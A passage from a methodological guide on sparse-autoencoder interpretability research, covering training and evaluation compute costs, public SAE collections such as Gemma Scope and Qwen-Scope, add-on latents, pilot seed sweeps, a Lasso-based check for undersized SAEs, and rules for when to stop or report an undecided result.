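Almost every row has another rival explanation, because reconstruction alone can't reliably separate concepts that always occur together (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In the invented example, if Republican dates occurred only in translations from French, a latent for translated text would look just like a latent for the calendar. Only examples that contain translated text without Republican dates, or the reverse, can tell the two apart.

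### Costs

Published SAE training times differ widely. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 30 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, on about 500 million tokens each, in 17 hours on two A800 GPUs, or slightly over one GPU-hour per SAE. Training 30 SAEs for Gemma-2-9B took 60 hours. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on one A100 for a single language-model SAE and 12 hours on two smaller GPUs for a vision SAE.

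At the first rate, the 40 SAEs of the basic design would take about 45 GPU-hours, although wide SAEs and longer training would increase this considerably. Running the studied model can take more compute than training the SAEs, so it helps to save the activations and reuse them. *SPARC* (2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on stored activations from three image and text encoders in under 25 minutes on one H100. Storage then becomes the constraint, since 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B take up about 2.3 terabytes at two bytes per number.

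Evaluation can also take a lot of compute. Chanin's full set of benchmarks on snapshots of 16 SAEs took roughly 500 to 650 H100-hours. A study of one concept needs far less, because it runs only on its own labelled inputs.

#### Public SAEs

Few groups could produce a large collection of SAEs. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute for Gemma Scope and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes. Anyone can use these SAEs for the first three tests and part of the fourth, but the collections weren't designed as controlled experiments, and several factors change together.

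| Collection | Widths and L0 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Two widths at most layers, more at a few; several L0 levels | Wider SAEs had more training tokens, and all SAEs share a seed |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 16k and 262k among others; small, medium and large L0 | A Matryoshka loss, so comparisons with Gemma Scope also change the SAE design |
| Qwen-Scope, dense models | One width per model; L0 of 50 and 100 | No comparison of widths within a model |
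| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32k with an L0 of 50; 128k with an L0 of 100 | Width and L0 change together |

The details for Gemma Scope 2 come from *Beyond a Bag of Features*, and those for the Qwen models from *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used only public SAEs. They compared two widths on each of three Gemma 2 models and always took the SAE with an L0 closest to 100. A fixed rule like this prevents researchers from picking whichever L0 gives the best result. Their SAE features often beat a probe on the activations, but the probe used only the last token and the SAE features came from the whole text, so some of the advantage may come from the extra tokens. A study looking for a missing concept should give the probe and the latents the same tokens.

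Researchers can't tell from public SAEs whether different training data or another seed would have produced a latent. To test this, they have to train their own SAEs.

#### Adding latents to an existing SAE

Training a small second SAE on the errors of a public one takes less compute than training a large SAE from scratch, but it changes the data, the width and the L0 at once. A new latent for the concept would show that the activations contain it, but not which of the three changes produced the latent.

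Training two add-ons to the same frozen SAE would isolate the effect of the concept examples. Both add-ons would have the same number of latents, L0 and number of training steps. They would also train on the same passages, except that the second add-on's corpus would replace the concept with a neutral alternative. If only the first add-on learned a latent for the concept across several seeds, the examples caused the difference. Sharing the frozen SAE would also remove much of the variation between seeds.

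Adding randomly initialised latents to the old SAE seems to work about as well for reconstruction as using a second SAE. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, both methods explained the same share of the variance on UN debates, but adding latents to the old SAE left slightly more latents active (64 compared with 61). Fine-tuning the whole SAE is riskier for this purpose because new latents can displace old ones.

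#### Pilot sweeps

A small pilot sweep can show how much scores vary between seeds and whether the learning rates are reasonable. Three seeds at two widths and two levels of L0 require 12 SAEs per corpus. The sweep should also include a few SAEs at the largest width the compute budget allows, with the most common version of the concept. In the invented example, a pilot with only 16k SAEs would have shown no benefit from more data, and the researchers might have abandoned the correct explanation. If none of the widest SAEs has a latent for the concept, a full grid of smaller SAEs is unlikely to produce one.

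### A check for an SAE that is too small

In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) propose a simple warning sign that an SAE has too few latents. They want to estimate the effect of a treatment when a text's content influences both the treatment and the outcome. For example, an article's topic may affect both the device people read it on and whether they share it. The analysis then has to adjust for the topic, which they represent with SAE latents.

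Their procedure first looks for the latents that predict the treatment:

1. Fit a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty, which sets most weights to zero, and keep the latents with nonzero weights.
2. On held-out texts, use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether all the latents together predict the treatment better than the selected ones do.
3. If they do, weaken the penalty so that the regression selects more latents, and repeat.

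Zhong and colleagues conclude that a larger SAE is probably needed when the procedure selects nearly all latents. With 128 latents, the procedure usually selected only some of them, with medians above 40 in the more complex settings. With 32 latents, it selected nearly all of them when the text had several classes or labels, but only a subset when there was one binary topic.

Both SAEs kept a quarter of their latents active, so the smaller one had a lower L0 (8, compared with 32 for the larger one), which may explain some of the difference. The number of selected latents varied a lot between simulations, from 22 to 109 in one group of ten runs with the larger SAE, so a single run could be misleading.

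The check works in only one direction, as Zhong and colleagues stress. Selecting few latents doesn't show that the SAE is large enough. If an SAE has dropped a concept completely, none of its latents carries the missing information, so the likelihood-ratio test detects nothing and the procedure stops early. To detect the loss, researchers need to compare the latents with a probe on the original activations.

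Researchers can apply the same check to a missing concept by predicting the concept's label instead of the treatment. The check is useful for the small SAEs common in applied work, but much less useful for wide ones. A Lasso regression generally selects no more latents than it has training examples, so with 1,000 labelled texts it could not select nearly all of 16,000 latents.

### When to stop

Researchers who only want to know whether the activations contain the concept can stop once they find either a latent that passes held-out tests, in an SAE of any design, or a linear probe that beats its baselines. Those who want to know why a particular SAE missed the concept can stop once one explanation has passed a test that could have refuted it and its closest rival has failed such a test.

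Researchers should set a limit on the number of SAEs before seeing any results. Adding seeds until a difference passes the threshold makes a false positive much more likely. It is better to run a planned first stage to estimate the variation between seeds, then train a fixed number of new SAEs for the final comparison.

"Undecided" is the right verdict in several situations:

- The probe does only slightly better than its baselines, and the labels are too few or too noisy to improve it.
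- After all the planned seeds, the effect is still smaller than $\Delta^*$.
- Two rows of the table of patterns fit equally well, and the test that would separate them is unaffordable.
- The widest SAEs were still improving when training ended, so their lack of a latent may be temporary.
- No available text contains the concept without its usual companion.

An undecided result can still narrow the possibilities if researchers report the range of effects it allows. Suppose more examples raise the average $F_1$ by 0.04, and $\Delta^*$ is 0.09. The data are then compatible with anything from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.13. The extra examples may not help at all, but a gain of 0.5, like the one in the invented example, is very unlikely at that width and L0.
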